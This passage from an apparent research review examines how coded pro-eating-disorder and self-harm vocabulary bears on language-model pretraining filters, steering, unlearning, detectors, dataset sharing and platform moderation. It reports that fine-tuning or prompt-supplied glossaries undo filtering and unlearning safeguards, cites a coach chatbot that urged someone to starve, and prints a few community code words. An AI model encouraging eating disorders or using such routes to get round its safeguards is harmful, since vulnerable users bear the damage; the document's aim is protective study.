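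They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which uses probes like those other researchers trained on self-harm posts. The probes find a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity, and steering shifts the numbers away from it while the model writes. Another was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two sets of prompts.

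| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the model trained with forum posts was more toxic than the one trained without them, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples mixes its representation of toxicity with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those ideas. They think more examples give toxicity a more distinct direction in the model. Consistent with this, their probes were slightly more accurate on the model with the most forum text.

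The benefit is less certain than the table suggests. Strong steering damaged ordinary text prediction more in the model with forum posts. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean model, which do about equal damage. On the prompts in the table, the model with forum posts still has the better (lower) score, 8.2 to 19.8. On the second set, it has no advantage, scoring 14.3 to the clean model's 13.3.

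Ten percent is also far more than the share of self-harm and pro-ED pages in web text. Li and colleagues found that toxicity after steering was lowest at that level and rose again when they added more forum posts. Their result is a reason to doubt that removing bad text always helps, but it doesn't show how much pro-ED text a company should keep.

Both experiments also concern rude and hateful language. Perspective API would probably catch much meanspo, but a friendly post congratulating someone on not eating contains nothing rude.

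### The words and the encouragement

Filtering may work better on facts than on attitudes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text. They suggest it can't do the same for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, because these need no special information. They tested two small models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it complied more readily when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

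Pro-ED posts contain both facts, such as the meaning of "thinspo", and tendencies, such as urging someone to starve. A model can urge someone to starve without using coded vocabulary, as with the coach character that Futurism found. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a filter could remove the knowledge a model needs to recognise a member of the community but leave much of its capacity to encourage them to starve.

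A model can still learn to refuse a subject it knows little about. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they deleted whole documents, and for others they deleted only the medical tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but their internal activations could still be used to distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model's. After the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often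 as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. It was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, because the words in both were unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford think toxicity is different because toxic posts consist mostly of words that appear elsewhere in the model's training data.

By the same reasoning, a filtered model might learn to be careful when it meets "thyghgapp", which looks like nothing else in its training data, but "#Cat" would not stand out in this way. The model would also have to distinguish someone promoting an eating disorder from someone describing their recovery. The difficulty with medical subjects suggests that filtering would damage this ability most.

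### How long does filtered knowledge stay out?

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

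The unfiltered model scored 43.6% on a multiple-choice test of the removed biology, and the model with the milder filter scored 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%. The two models had about the same general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on biology papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining.

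*DETER* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for medicine. Its largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model may learn the style of medical writing long before it can answer hard questions. But they show that a filter can seem more or less lasting depending on the test.

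Filtered models could use facts missing from their training when the prompt supplied them, without any further training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract.

### A glossary is a few pages long

This matters more for code words than for biology. One abstract can answer one question, but technical work requires many facts that depend on each other, and knowing which ones to look up. O'Brien and colleagues used more than 24,000 documents to try to restore the biology knowledge, and they say that creating the datasets and tests that included those documents cost over $200,000.

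One sentence is usually enough to define a code word, and a model already knows everything else in that sentence. A hundred definitions of 20 words each would total 2,000 words, which fits easily into a prompt. No experiment has tested such a glossary on a model that never learned the vocabulary, but the results with abstracts and Llama 3.3's improvement on forum slang once it had example posts both suggest that it would work.

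If this vocabulary were left out of training, the people most likely to define it for the model would be those who want the model to use it, such as the creator of a persona chatbot. Someone who mentions a relapse has no reason to explain their slang. Leaving the vocabulary out would therefore make it harder for the model to recognize the slang in ordinary conversations, and would delay a determined user by only a few minutes.

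A company could add its own glossary so that the model recognizes these terms again, but that would put back most of what the company had removed.

As an alternative to deletion, *Safety Pretraining* describes using a language model to rewrite harmful pages so that they explain the risks. A rewritten page about eating disorders could explain a coded word without encouraging the disorder. But the rewriting model would need to interpret the word correctly, and a model trained on pages in a clinician's tone might not learn how community members use it.

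### Unlearning

A company can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. This has been difficult for years. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further training on other text made models' unprompted writing less toxic, but that the models still produced toxic language when prompted.

Newer methods change a model's internal numbers, and their effects are still easy to undo. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, one of the best of these methods, which scrambles how a model represents the unwanted subject. In their largest models, an attacker needed one-thirteenth as much medical text to reverse RMU as to reverse the effect of filtering medical tokens out of the training data.

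*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats dangerous knowledge and toxic language as separate problems because models seem to process them differently. A company might likewise need one method for the code words and another for language that encourages eating disorders or self-harm.

Some methods could impair recognition more than filtering does. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the biology abstracts in their prompts. That is useful against weapons research, but applied to self-harm slang, it might leave a model unable to understand a user who had just explained what a word meant. Further training combined with an abstract in the prompt also defeated every safeguard they tried, including circuit breaking.

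### A general model and a restricted detector

A company could give the public a general model that had never learned the vocabulary and use a separate detector that had learned it to check the messages. Only the company's safety staff would have access to the detector.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to get two versions of a model from one training run. The method channels what the model learns about a chosen subject into a separate set of its internal numbers. Developers can then delete those numbers for the public version and keep them in a fuller version for approved users. In the paper's tests with biology, strict separation left even the full version weak in the subject. Looser separation fixed this, but the public version then lost most, but not all, of the knowledge.

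The extra computation would probably be manageable. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train their model. Training a second large model from scratch would roughly double the computation needed for training, but a detector can be much smaller. If the general model had 100 billion parameters and the detector 1 billion, the detector would need about a hundredth as much computation to process each message. Keeping the detector up to date would take more computation, and new labelled posts might not be enough. Longpre and colleagues found that models with older pretraining text did worse on newer material, even after further training on recent examples.

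The larger drawback is that the general model becomes less able to catch what the detector misses. Suppose 100 users write coded messages about self-harm and the detector finds 90. A general model trained on the vocabulary might recognise 6 of the other 10, while one trained without it might recognise only 2, from the surrounding words. These numbers are invented, but the same loss occurs whenever the vocabulary would have helped the general model catch a message the detector missed.

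A parent who found "thinspo" in a child's messages also couldn't use the general model to find out what it meant, and someone in recovery would have to describe their experience to it in clinical language. The company could approve some of these people for the fuller version, but a worried parent is unlikely to apply for access.

The arrangement also depends on the company controlling both the model and the detector. Once the company publishes the model for anyone to download, a user can run it without the detector and give it a glossary of the coded terms.

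A company can run a specialised detector without making its general model ignorant, so keeping material out of the general model has to bring enough benefit on its own to outweigh these drawbacks. It might do so for detailed instructions on how to cause injury, which are closer to the technical knowledge in the biology experiments. For the vocabulary itself, the benefit is probably small, and users who never explain their words would lose the most.

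## How can detectors be built and shared without spreading the material?

Researchers need examples of the posts a detector should find in order to build it, and other researchers need those examples to check the results. But a published list of coded terms can lead someone with an eating disorder to the posts, and it also shows the community which of its terms outsiders have learned.

The size of this risk is hard to judge. Committed members already know the words, and few teenagers read conference papers, but search engines index the papers and language models train on them. Some of the terms have also fallen out of use by the time a paper appears, which makes the list less dangerous but also less useful for detection.

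### What researchers have published

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Bickham and colleagues, prints its full list of search keywords in an appendix. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* includes a table that pairs TikTok hashtags with GPT-4's summaries of the videos under each one. The table lets readers check the surprising finding that most of these tags led to videos about recovery. If the videos had been harmful, the same table would have shown readers where to find them.

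Researchers also reuse lists of terms from earlier studies. *EDTok* (2025) assembled a large collection of TikTok videos about eating disorders, partly by searching for hashtags from earlier papers. Reusing terms makes studies easier to compare, but researchers who search with old terms keep finding the people who still use them. *EDTT*, by Shaveet, Viranda and Choudhury, warns that collections based on hashtags, descriptions or titles may be irrelevant or unrepresentative.

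Relying on a keyword list can also let harmful videos into the set of harmless examples. To get comparison videos for *Tied In on TikTok*, Bickham and colleagues repeated the *EDTok* search but excluded anything with a term related to eating disorders. A pro-ED video labeled only with a code missing from their list could have ended up among the 37,530 comparison videos. A detector trained with such videos as harmless examples would learn to treat the code as harmless.

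Other researchers avoid users' posts entirely, as Sheen and colleagues did with their scripts and *Food Noise & False Safety* did with its prompts. Researchers can publish invented prompts without exposing anyone's words. But these prompts contain only what the researchers thought to include, and those in *Food Noise & False Safety* contained no slang. This makes them poorly suited to training a detector to recognize coded vocabulary, though they are a reasonable way to test a chatbot's advice.

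### Restricting or rewriting the examples

Researchers can keep real posts and limit who sees them, for instance by asking applicants to explain their project and sign an agreement not to republish anything. This preserves the original spellings, pictures and context. But it slows independent checks and favours large institutions, which can get approval more easily than a small eating-disorder charity can.

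Another approach is to publish only the posts' identification numbers, so that approved researchers have to fetch the posts from the platform. They then can't retrieve anything the writer has since deleted, as the writer presumably wanted. However, platforms also delete posts, and are most likely to delete the worst ones. A team that fetched the posts two years later would get a milder collection, and its detector's scores wouldn't be comparable with the original ones.

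Sharing the data with some details removed is less restrictive. The *EDTT Dataset*, a set of annotated pro-ED TikTok posts, is open to download but omits some variables for privacy under TikTok's research terms. This helps protect the people who posted, but it wouldn't hide a coded term that appeared in the remaining fields.

Paraphrasing a post helps protect its author, because someone might find the author by searching for an exact quotation. But people who paraphrase tend to correct the unusual spellings that the detector needs to learn from. If the paraphrase keeps the code word, the dataset still spreads it.

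A partial solution would be to replace a current respelling with an old one of the same kind. "Thyghgapp" could stand in for a newer word with a swapped vowel and an extra letter, so readers would see how the disguise works without learning the newer word. This wouldn't work for an everyday word such as "cat", because the detector has to learn how people use that word, both in its ordinary sense and as code.

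Researchers can also have a language model write the examples, as Ghosh and colleagues did for 1,000 of their training posts on self-harm. These posts don't expose anyone's real distress, and a team can produce as many as it wants. But the model can only use codes from its training data or ones that someone supplies, so it will probably overuse familiar terms. A detector could score well on such posts and still miss what people are writing now. Synthetic posts are therefore better suited to training than to testing, which should use real posts that the researchers don't publish.

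Anyone with a copy of a model tuned to write like a pro-ED community, such as the ones Chu and colleagues trained, could generate harmful posts indefinitely. Releasing the model would therefore spread more material than releasing the posts it learned from. A team can publish its method and scores without releasing the model.

### Sharing the detector instead of the data

A team could release a trained classifier without the posts or word list behind it. Other platforms could use it immediately, and nobody would have a word list to read. But anyone who can run the classifier can test how it responds to a given word. The film narrators in Zhao's study could already check their captions with commercial tools before posting. The team could make such testing harder by running the classifier on its own server and giving access only to approved users.

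Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A reader of a word list may notice that one entry is a common first name, or that another is used mainly by people in recovery. A reader who has only the classifier would have to discover such problems from its errors. The team could help by publishing the dates of the training posts and the false-alarm rates for particular groups, such as people writing about recovery.

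Describing how people form codes reveals less than sharing a word list or an open classifier. Researchers can illustrate a list of code types, like the one by Firoozfar and colleagues, with terms that have been in print for years. But a moderator who knows that ordinary words sometimes acquire a second meaning still doesn't know which words have, so someone has to give those words to the moderator or the model privately.

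The detector's output can also spread the material if every report quotes the post it flagged. A system could instead return a label and a short reason, such as "possible self-harm disclosure: everyday word used as a code, with a mention of relapse". Moderators could then sort cases without reading each post in full, and the company's records wouldn't become a glossary of coded terms. But moderators would have to trust the reason, and Chance and Chang's results with reclaimed slurs suggest that a fluent reason is weak evidence that the decision is correct. Moderators should be able to open the original post before removing anything, and the company should regularly check a sample of posts against their labels.

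### A dataset that keeps up with the codes

*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* proposes a collection that would record the image, sound and text of each video. Researchers would keep adding videos, and the rules for inclusion would change as the community's references change.

The paper's main example is a video of an empty bowl, set to slow music with lyrics about wanting a perfect body. The word "breakfast" appears on the screen, and the description has a single hashtag that most people use for an unrelated subject. Each part is harmless on its own, but someone who knows the community would understand the combination immediately.

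Some invented numbers show how much a combination can add. Suppose one video in 500 is pro-ED, and each of the four parts is three times as common in pro-ED videos as in others. A video with one of the parts has about a 0.6% chance of being pro-ED. If the parts occur independently of each other, a video with all four has odds of 81 to 499, or a chance of about 14%. That may be enough to justify a closer look, though not removal. The calculation probably understates the effect, because the parts also change each other's meaning, as when a full bowl makes "Breakfast" an ordinary caption.

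The date matters because the same video can deserve different labels at different times. K-pop imagery, for example, was less often associated with pro-ED content before the early 2020s. A detector trained on older videos would treat it as irrelevant, while one trained only on recent pro-ED videos might flag ordinary fans. Dated examples would let researchers see when an association appeared and whether it later faded. They would need dates for the labels as well as the videos, since an annotator in 2026 may read a meaning into a 2019 video that its maker never intended.

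Under the proposal, contributors would send in videos while using their apps as usual. Software would transcribe the speech, read the on-screen text and identify objects, and annotators would correct its mistakes. People with current, first-hand knowledge of the material would explain what the references mean. They might include people in recovery who keep coming across it. Clinicians would then judge whether each video promotes behaviour that is a recognised part of an eating disorder.

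So far, the team has made the small *EDTT* collection and is building a prototype of the larger system. There is no evidence yet that a regularly updated dataset makes detectors more accurate. The proposal also doesn't specify who could use the data, and a well-explained collection of current codes would reveal more than most lists in earlier papers. The paper itself prints several codes and video stills. The team could reduce the risk by giving the newest data only to vetted researchers and moderators, and publishing older data once people had largely stopped using the codes in it.

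### Signals between companies

Companies can exchange what they know without publishing it. In September 2024 the Mental Health Coalition, an American nonprofit, launched Thrive, a programme through which companies warn each other about suicide and self-harm content. Meta, Snap and TikTok were the founding members, and Meta supplied the technology. Davis (2024), Meta's head of safety, wrote in *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online* that the companies would begin with graphic images and videos and with viral challenges. Davis added that the first signals they shared would include nothing that identified an account or a person.

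The companies share hashes, numerical codes that software computes from a file. A company that receives a hash can look for matching files on its own platform without anyone sending the file itself. This helps find reposts of a graphic video, but it does little to catch a new photograph with a coded caption, which has no earlier copy to match.

Hashes would also be a weak way to hide a list of words, because anyone could hash likely words and see which ones matched. Only 434 strings differ from "thighgap" by one added, removed or replaced letter, and roughly 90,000 differ by two such changes. An ordinary laptop could check them all almost instantly, so companies that want to share vocabulary have to rely on agreements and access controls.

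Thrive's scope seems to have grown. The Mental Health Coalition's *2024 Impact Report* (2025) lists Discord, Patreon and Pinterest as new members that autumn. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, joined in early 2026. Its *Safer Internet Day* (2026) describes signals about eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm. In May, Roblox (2026) added that the signals could concern chat or text. If they include coded terms, Thrive could warn platforms about new vocabulary without publishing it, but neither Roblox announcement explains what a text signal contains.

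The coalition's report on 2024 doesn't give the number of signals shared or posts removed, so it can't show whether the programme worked in its first months. More detailed figures are available for Lantern, a similar programme that targets child sexual exploitation and runs on the same Meta technology. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals shared that year, including 32,729 keywords and prompts for AI systems. Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content as a result. The report doesn't give separate results for the keywords, but it shows that companies can exchange a large vocabulary privately.

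Lantern's members must review each signal and may act only if they find a violation of their own rules. They also delete signals, including 609 keywords in 2025, and the Tech Coalition acknowledges that some signals stop being useful as offenders change tactics. Both practices would suit self-harm codes, which also change and often have innocent uses. Unless each company does its own review, one company's mistake about a recovery post could remove it from several platforms.

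Lantern's members also share information about accounts to stop offenders who move between platforms. This would be a bad practice to copy for self-harm, because someone who posts about their own self-harm may be in danger and isn't a suspect. If companies shared that person's account details, the person might stop looking for help anywhere online.

### The people in the data

Besides its videos, *EDTok* contains 388,332 comments and 188,379 replies, from January 2019 to June 2024. The collection is public, and its structure lets researchers reconstruct conversations. Bickham and colleagues used these conversations to study how people in these communities support and influence each other, which they couldn't have learned from invented posts. But a person who replied to a stranger's video about relapse probably didn't expect the reply to become research data, even though anyone could read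 it at the time.

A person who recovers and deletes a video can't delete a researcher's copy of it. *Tied In on TikTok* also used 200 videos that another team had labelled, and this set included the original video files. Teams could respect people's deletions by periodically checking which posts are still online and removing the others from any version they share, though they would lose some of the record of what moderators had removed.

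Asking permission is better for the people involved, but it changes who is in the data. The young people in Qadir and colleagues' study and the Ash users in Stamatis and colleagues' audit had all agreed to share their conversations. People who hide an illness from everyone are less likely to agree, and they may also be the most likely to write in code. Even when one participant in a private exchange consents, the friend who replied may not have been asked.

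Contacting thousands of people about their public posts is often impractical, and an unexpected message about an old post could upset someone. Researchers can still keep usernames and searchable quotations out of their papers, collect only what they need, and ask people with experience of these conditions to review the plan before the research starts.

### The people who label it

Somebody has to look at the posts. If the 43,040 *EDTok* videos last 30 seconds on average, watching all of them once would take about 360 hours, or nine 40-hour weeks. Bickham and colleagues avoided most of this viewing by having Gemini sort the collection. Finer categories require more human work, as the specialists did for Chu and colleagues' videos about muscle dysmorphia. A second or third opinion makes a label more reliable, but each one requires another person to watch the video.

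This problem is most serious for the proposal for dated datasets, because the people who best understand the codes may be recovering from the illness. The proposal cites an estimate that TikTok's algorithm delivers over 4,000% more pro-ED videos to people with eating disorders than to people without them. These contributors have therefore probably seen many such videos already, and some may find it satisfying to help remove them. But explaining a video takes closer attention than scrolling past it, and being useful to a project could give someone a reason to keep looking.

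Letting a model screen the videos first would reduce an annotator's total exposure but make each hour of work worse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 videos are harmful. An annotator who watched all 10,000 would find one in 50 harmful. If a model selected 500 videos, 180 of them harmful, the annotator would see fewer harmful videos, but they would make up more than a third of the videos watched. Limiting hours alone wouldn't prevent this, so a team should also limit how many harmful videos a person sees in a session and mix in harmless ones.

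Annotators could often work from a transcript or a small, blurred image and open the full video only when they need it. They should be able to skip a video or leave the project without losing pay, and they should have access to a clinician who isn't their supervisor. Asking people in recovery a few questions about what a reference means may be safer than giving them a queue of videos to label.

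## What should happen once coded material is recognised?

Even when a platform is certain that a tag is code for self-harm, it still has to decide how to respond to each post that uses it. One person may put the tag on a picture meant to encourage others to self-harm, while another may put it on a post saying that they have relapsed and are frightened.

The possible responses differ in what they do to the person and in how much reason they give people to invent a new code.

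| Response | What it does to the person | Does it reward a new code? |
|---|---|---|
| Search ban | Hides everything under the term, including posts about recovery | Yes, because a new spelling works immediately |
| Advisory | Interrupts the search with a warning or offer of help | Slightly, because a new spelling avoids the interruption |
| Removing posts or accounts | Takes away writing, contacts and sometimes a whole group | Yes, because the person has a lot to lose |
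| Reduced recommendation | Leaves the post up but shows it to fewer strangers | Yes, if a new word restores the audience |
| Link to help | Offers a service that the person may not want | Very little |
| Chatbot refusal | Leaves the person without an answer | Yes, if rewording the message gets one |
| Supportive chatbot reply | Answers in a way that takes the illness into account | Very little, because the person gains from being understood |
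| Referral to a person | Offers trained help, but may raise fears about police or parents | Yes, if it happens without the person's agreement |

Most of the last column is inference. The respellings that followed Instagram's hashtag bans are evidence about search bans, but there is much less evidence about the other responses.

Platforms also have to allow for detection errors. When harmful posts are rare, most of the posts a detector flags may be harmless. Removing them all would hurt many people, while showing each writer a link to help would do them little harm.

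### Alternatives to a search ban

A search ban can protect someone who types in a common term out of curiosity. *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age* cites an experiment in which people who spent 25 minutes on a pro-ED site were more likely to feel low, see themselves as heavier and think about their weight.

Munmun De Choudhury and her colleagues, who studied Instagram hashtags, wanted to replace the bans with links to help on the results page. They also wanted the search box to suggest recovery terms instead of pro-ED ones. De Choudhury said in Georgia Tech's press release that a search now produced dozens of similar pro-ED terms that Instagram had not censored. If so, Instagram's own search was helping to spread the new spellings.

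Leaving a term searchable removes most of the reason to respell it, but a curious teenager can then scroll past the links and reach the material. Changing the suggestions doesn't have this drawback, and Instagram could do it whether or not it bans the term.

It is less clear that people looking for thinspiration would choose a recovery term. *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* (Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues, 2012) studied 242,710 photos from 491 Flickr users. The pro-anorexia and recovery communities each interacted with their own members more than the researchers expected. A search suggestion could lead people to recovery posts they would otherwise rarely see, but they may still not be interested.

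### What removal does to people

For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) followed eating-disorder groups online for two years as part of a wider study of mental illness on social media. They also interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderation.

Some participants had used their posts as a diary. One woman, whom the researchers call Andrea, had written down her intrusive thoughts, and when she reread them during recovery she saw that she was having fewer. Most participants kept no copies, so they lost this record when a platform deleted their posts.

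Other users lost contact with people who supported them. Tumblr closed the blog of a woman called Dani and never answered her request for an explanation. This cut her off from users who had told her she was not alone, and she said she became depressed because she had nobody to talk to. She later opened new accounts but mostly reads, because she worries that someone will report her if she replies to a post about eating disorders. After Reddit banned a large support group, a former member wrote that they had been trying to recover and now felt a strong urge to purge.

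Removal also affected people who were not promoting eating disorders. A participant called Grace was trying to regain weight when Instagram took down one of her selfies because she looked too thin. The removal left her feeling "unworthy to be seen".

In some cases, though, removal did what a platform would want. A participant called Sasha opened a new Instagram account "instantly" after a ban, but what she posted there was "not as intense". Another, Christy, stopped posting thinspiration but still saved it for herself. Feuston and colleagues see this kind of self-censorship as pressure to hide an illness, but self-censorship also meant that other vulnerable people saw less thinspiration. The study can't show which effect matters more, because the researchers interviewed people who had lost posts, not people who would have seen them. They also recruited partly through an online support community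 and Reddit, so they were less likely to reach anyone who left these groups after a ban and got better.

Platforms could avoid some of the harm without leaving everything up. Feuston and colleagues suggest hiding an account while moderators review it, instead of erasing it, and giving people a copy of what the platform removes. They also want platforms to explain their decisions. If an explanation names the offending word, the writer would know exactly what to change next time, so a platform might do better to describe only the problem ("this post encourages other people to stop eating").

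The researchers also favour warnings that users put on their own posts. Rose, a participant in recovery, could use Twitter safely because members of her group labelled posts about food or weight, so she could scroll past them. These labels depend on members wanting to protect each other, so they would offer little protection from someone who posts thinspiration to recruit others. A person who wants such material could also use the labels to find it.

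### Does stricter moderation prevent echo chambers?

Removal might be worth its drawbacks if it stopped pro-ED groups from growing. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* compares Twitter (now X), which the paper describes as lax, with TikTok, which blocks some searches, and Reddit, which banned forums that glorified eating disorders in 2018. It analyses 2.6 million tweets, 14,816 TikTok videos with more than 562,000 comments, and about 396,000 posts and comments from 46 Reddit forums.

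On Twitter, pro-anorexia tags formed a tight cluster. When the researchers grouped users who retweeted each other, four of the ten largest groups promoted anorexia, and members of these four rarely exchanged retweets with anyone else. On TikTok and Reddit, discussion of eating disorders focused more on recovery and was more mixed with other subjects. The researchers conclude that weak moderation lets echo chambers form, which amplify pro-anorexia talk and draw in more people.

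The evidence for the echo chambers is more uneven across platforms than this suggests. The team had no record of who interacted with whom on TikTok, so that part of the comparison covers only Twitter and Reddit, and it measures different things on each. A connection on Twitter means two people retweeted each other, while one on Reddit means somebody in one forum mentioned another forum, perhaps to warn people about it. The team also built the Reddit network from mentions in 54 forums, 28 of which it had added because they were highly connected to the forums already chosen, so the network was likely to look well integrated.

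Moderation may also have affected what the researchers could find. They searched TikTok and Twitter for the same words, but pro-ED users on TikTok had more reason to avoid those words. TikTok could therefore seem to have less pro-ED content partly because its users wrote in code.

Even with perfect data, a comparison of three platforms can't show that moderation caused the difference. The platforms attract different people and work in different ways. Reddit sorts discussion by topic and has volunteer moderators, for example, while Twitter users retweet posts to their own followers. The data also cover different periods, with six months of tweets and more than six years of TikTok videos.

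Strict moderation on one platform may also make another worse. Feuston and colleagues saw members of the banned Reddit groups join other sites. If many of them went to Twitter, the ban would have made Reddit look better and Twitter look worse without reducing the total amount of pro-ED talk. To test whether moderation works, researchers would need to follow the same people across platforms before and after a rule change, and compare them with similar people whom it didn't affect.

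On both Twitter and Reddit, posts about eating disorders expressed more sadness and anger than other posts, and the replies were more positive. The researchers interpret this as people venting and receiving support. The result is mildly reassuring about moderation because it suggests that support can survive on a moderated platform, at least for the people who are still there.

### Recommending it less

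A platform can leave a post up but stop showing it to people who didn't ask for it. This could help people who are drawn to the material but want to avoid it. In interviews for *The Association of Social Media Use and Eating Behaviour*, seven Belgian girls with anorexia described pro-ana posts as addictive. As they looked for more of these posts, their feeds showed them more. One said, "I keep looking for the positive but then the negative always comes back."

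Whether demoting posts encourages new codes depends on how the platform chooses the posts. If it demotes anything that contains a listed word, a writer who notices a drop in views can try another word. If it relies on the picture, or on which other posts the same viewers watch, a new word makes less difference.

Reddit's "quarantine" is a harsher version. A quarantined group stays open behind a warning screen, but Reddit removes it from search results and from non-subscribers' feeds. Morgan, a participant in Feuston and colleagues' study, had revived a group, and it was gaining hundreds of subscribers every few weeks. After the quarantine, new subscriptions stopped and members became reluctant to talk. If the group was encouraging illness, keeping newcomers away was a success. But the remaining members also heard less from outsiders, which is the isolation that worries the researchers who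 studied Twitter.

### Offering help during a search

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of advisories on eating-disorder or self-harm hashtags. The nearest evidence on eating disorders comes from search adverts. For *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements* (2018), Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues placed adverts on Bing in 2016 for people in the US who searched for terms such as "thinspo". Some adverts led to one of two health organisations, and others led to a pro-ana forum whose users had shown less harmful online behaviour than users of similar forums in the team's earlier research.

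| Advert shown | Searches for pro-ana content | Searches about self-harm | Searches for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the forum | −34.0% | −37.2% | Rose |
| For a health organisation | −15.5% | −3.2% | Fell |
| None from the study | +57.1% | +4.1% | Rose, but by less |

The researchers suggest that a message can steer people towards less harmful searches if it shows understanding and doesn't lecture them. But the results are a weak basis for sending anyone to a pro-ana forum. People clicked on the campaign's adverts only 217 times in 25,554 showings, so most people who saw the forum's advert probably never used it to visit the forum. Anyone who did join might also have searched less because they could read about these subjects on the forum instead.

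The groups are also oddly unequal. The paper describes a random choice among the three sites, so about 590 of the 1,763 people who saw an advert should have been in the forum group, but only 87 were. The Bing system also decided whether an advert appeared, partly by comparing advertisers' bids, so people who saw no adverts may have differed in other ways from those who did. More worryingly, searches about suicide rose slightly among people who saw the adverts repeatedly. The statistical model accounted for only 3% of the variation in those searches, so the rise may mean little, but a larger trial should check for it.

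Tumblr has used a list of coded terms to offer help. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) describes a system that recognised more than 1,300 mental health keywords and their variations, including slang and altered spellings. Anyone who searched for one saw links to services such as a suicide helpline and received a message from a chatbot run by the mental health nonprofit Koko. The chatbot could direct them to other users for support, to crisis lines or to a short course.

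The self-harm course took about eight minutes and taught other ways to cope with distress. Users started it 2,961 times and finished it 1,652 times. Among teenagers who finished, the average wish to stop self-harming rose from 2.63 to 2.97 on a five-point scale, and self-hatred fell from 5.69 to 5.07 on a seven-point scale.

These changes are small but encouraging. But the study had no control group, and its "after" scores come from people who had just completed the course, so it doesn't show whether they later hurt themselves less. An earlier randomised trial of a 30-minute version, with 565 participants, found similar immediate benefits over another programme. Dobias and colleagues don't report how many searches triggered the chatbot's message, so we can't tell what share of people accepted the offer, or whether people who searched in code were less likely to accept it. Still, the system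 gave users little reason to change their slang, since using it led only to an offer of help.

### Getting people to use the link

Many people who are given a helpline number ignore it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, tested a way to get more people to seek help, using Koko's peer-support app in 2017. Software and human moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, mostly about suicide or self-harm. All of them received a list of crisis services.

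The app then asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use the list, and only 21.8% said "very likely". It asked those who gave any other answer what was putting them off. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53.1%), that they didn't want anyone to call the police (42.5%) and that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%). The app responded to each reason in two or three sentences. For example, it told those who feared the police that fewer than 1% of calls lead to emergency services turning up.

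About half a day later, 48.9% of this group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who had received only the list. These figures exclude the 59% of participants who didn't answer the follow-up. If none of them used a service, the rates were 20.5% and 16.1%, and the extra messages led about one more person in 23 to use one. That is a useful gain for a few automated sentences, although using a service doesn't guarantee that it helps. The result is limited evidence about eating disorders, because they were the main concern of only about 35 of the people who answered.

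In one of the 24 studies reviewed in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, 44% of the callers whom a US suicide helpline referred to mental health care went on to use that care. Cost and people's attitudes were among the main obstacles for the rest. Even if a platform makes a service easier to contact, some users may still be unable to afford treatment.

Researchers are still testing basic ways to guide people towards help for suicide as well. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes plans for a Dutch trial modelled on Koko's and calls guiding reluctant people towards help online "relatively uncharted territory".

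### How a chatbot could answer

A chatbot can ask what a person means by a coded word instead of giving everyone who uses it the same response. Suppose someone writes in code that they have relapsed with self-harm and asks for a film to take their mind off it. If the chatbot refuses to discuss self-harm, it leaves them to deal with the urge alone. To support them, it could ask whether they are hurt and need medical care, suggest a film and mention someone they could talk to. It could use plain words to show that it understood the slang without adopting it.

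If the same person asks for meanspo instead, the chatbot shouldn't write it, but it can still ask how they are. The refusal should depend on what they want, not on the word they use, so the chatbot should refuse to write insults about someone's body under any name. If it refuses whenever it sees a listed term, users will learn to avoid the term, as they did on Instagram.

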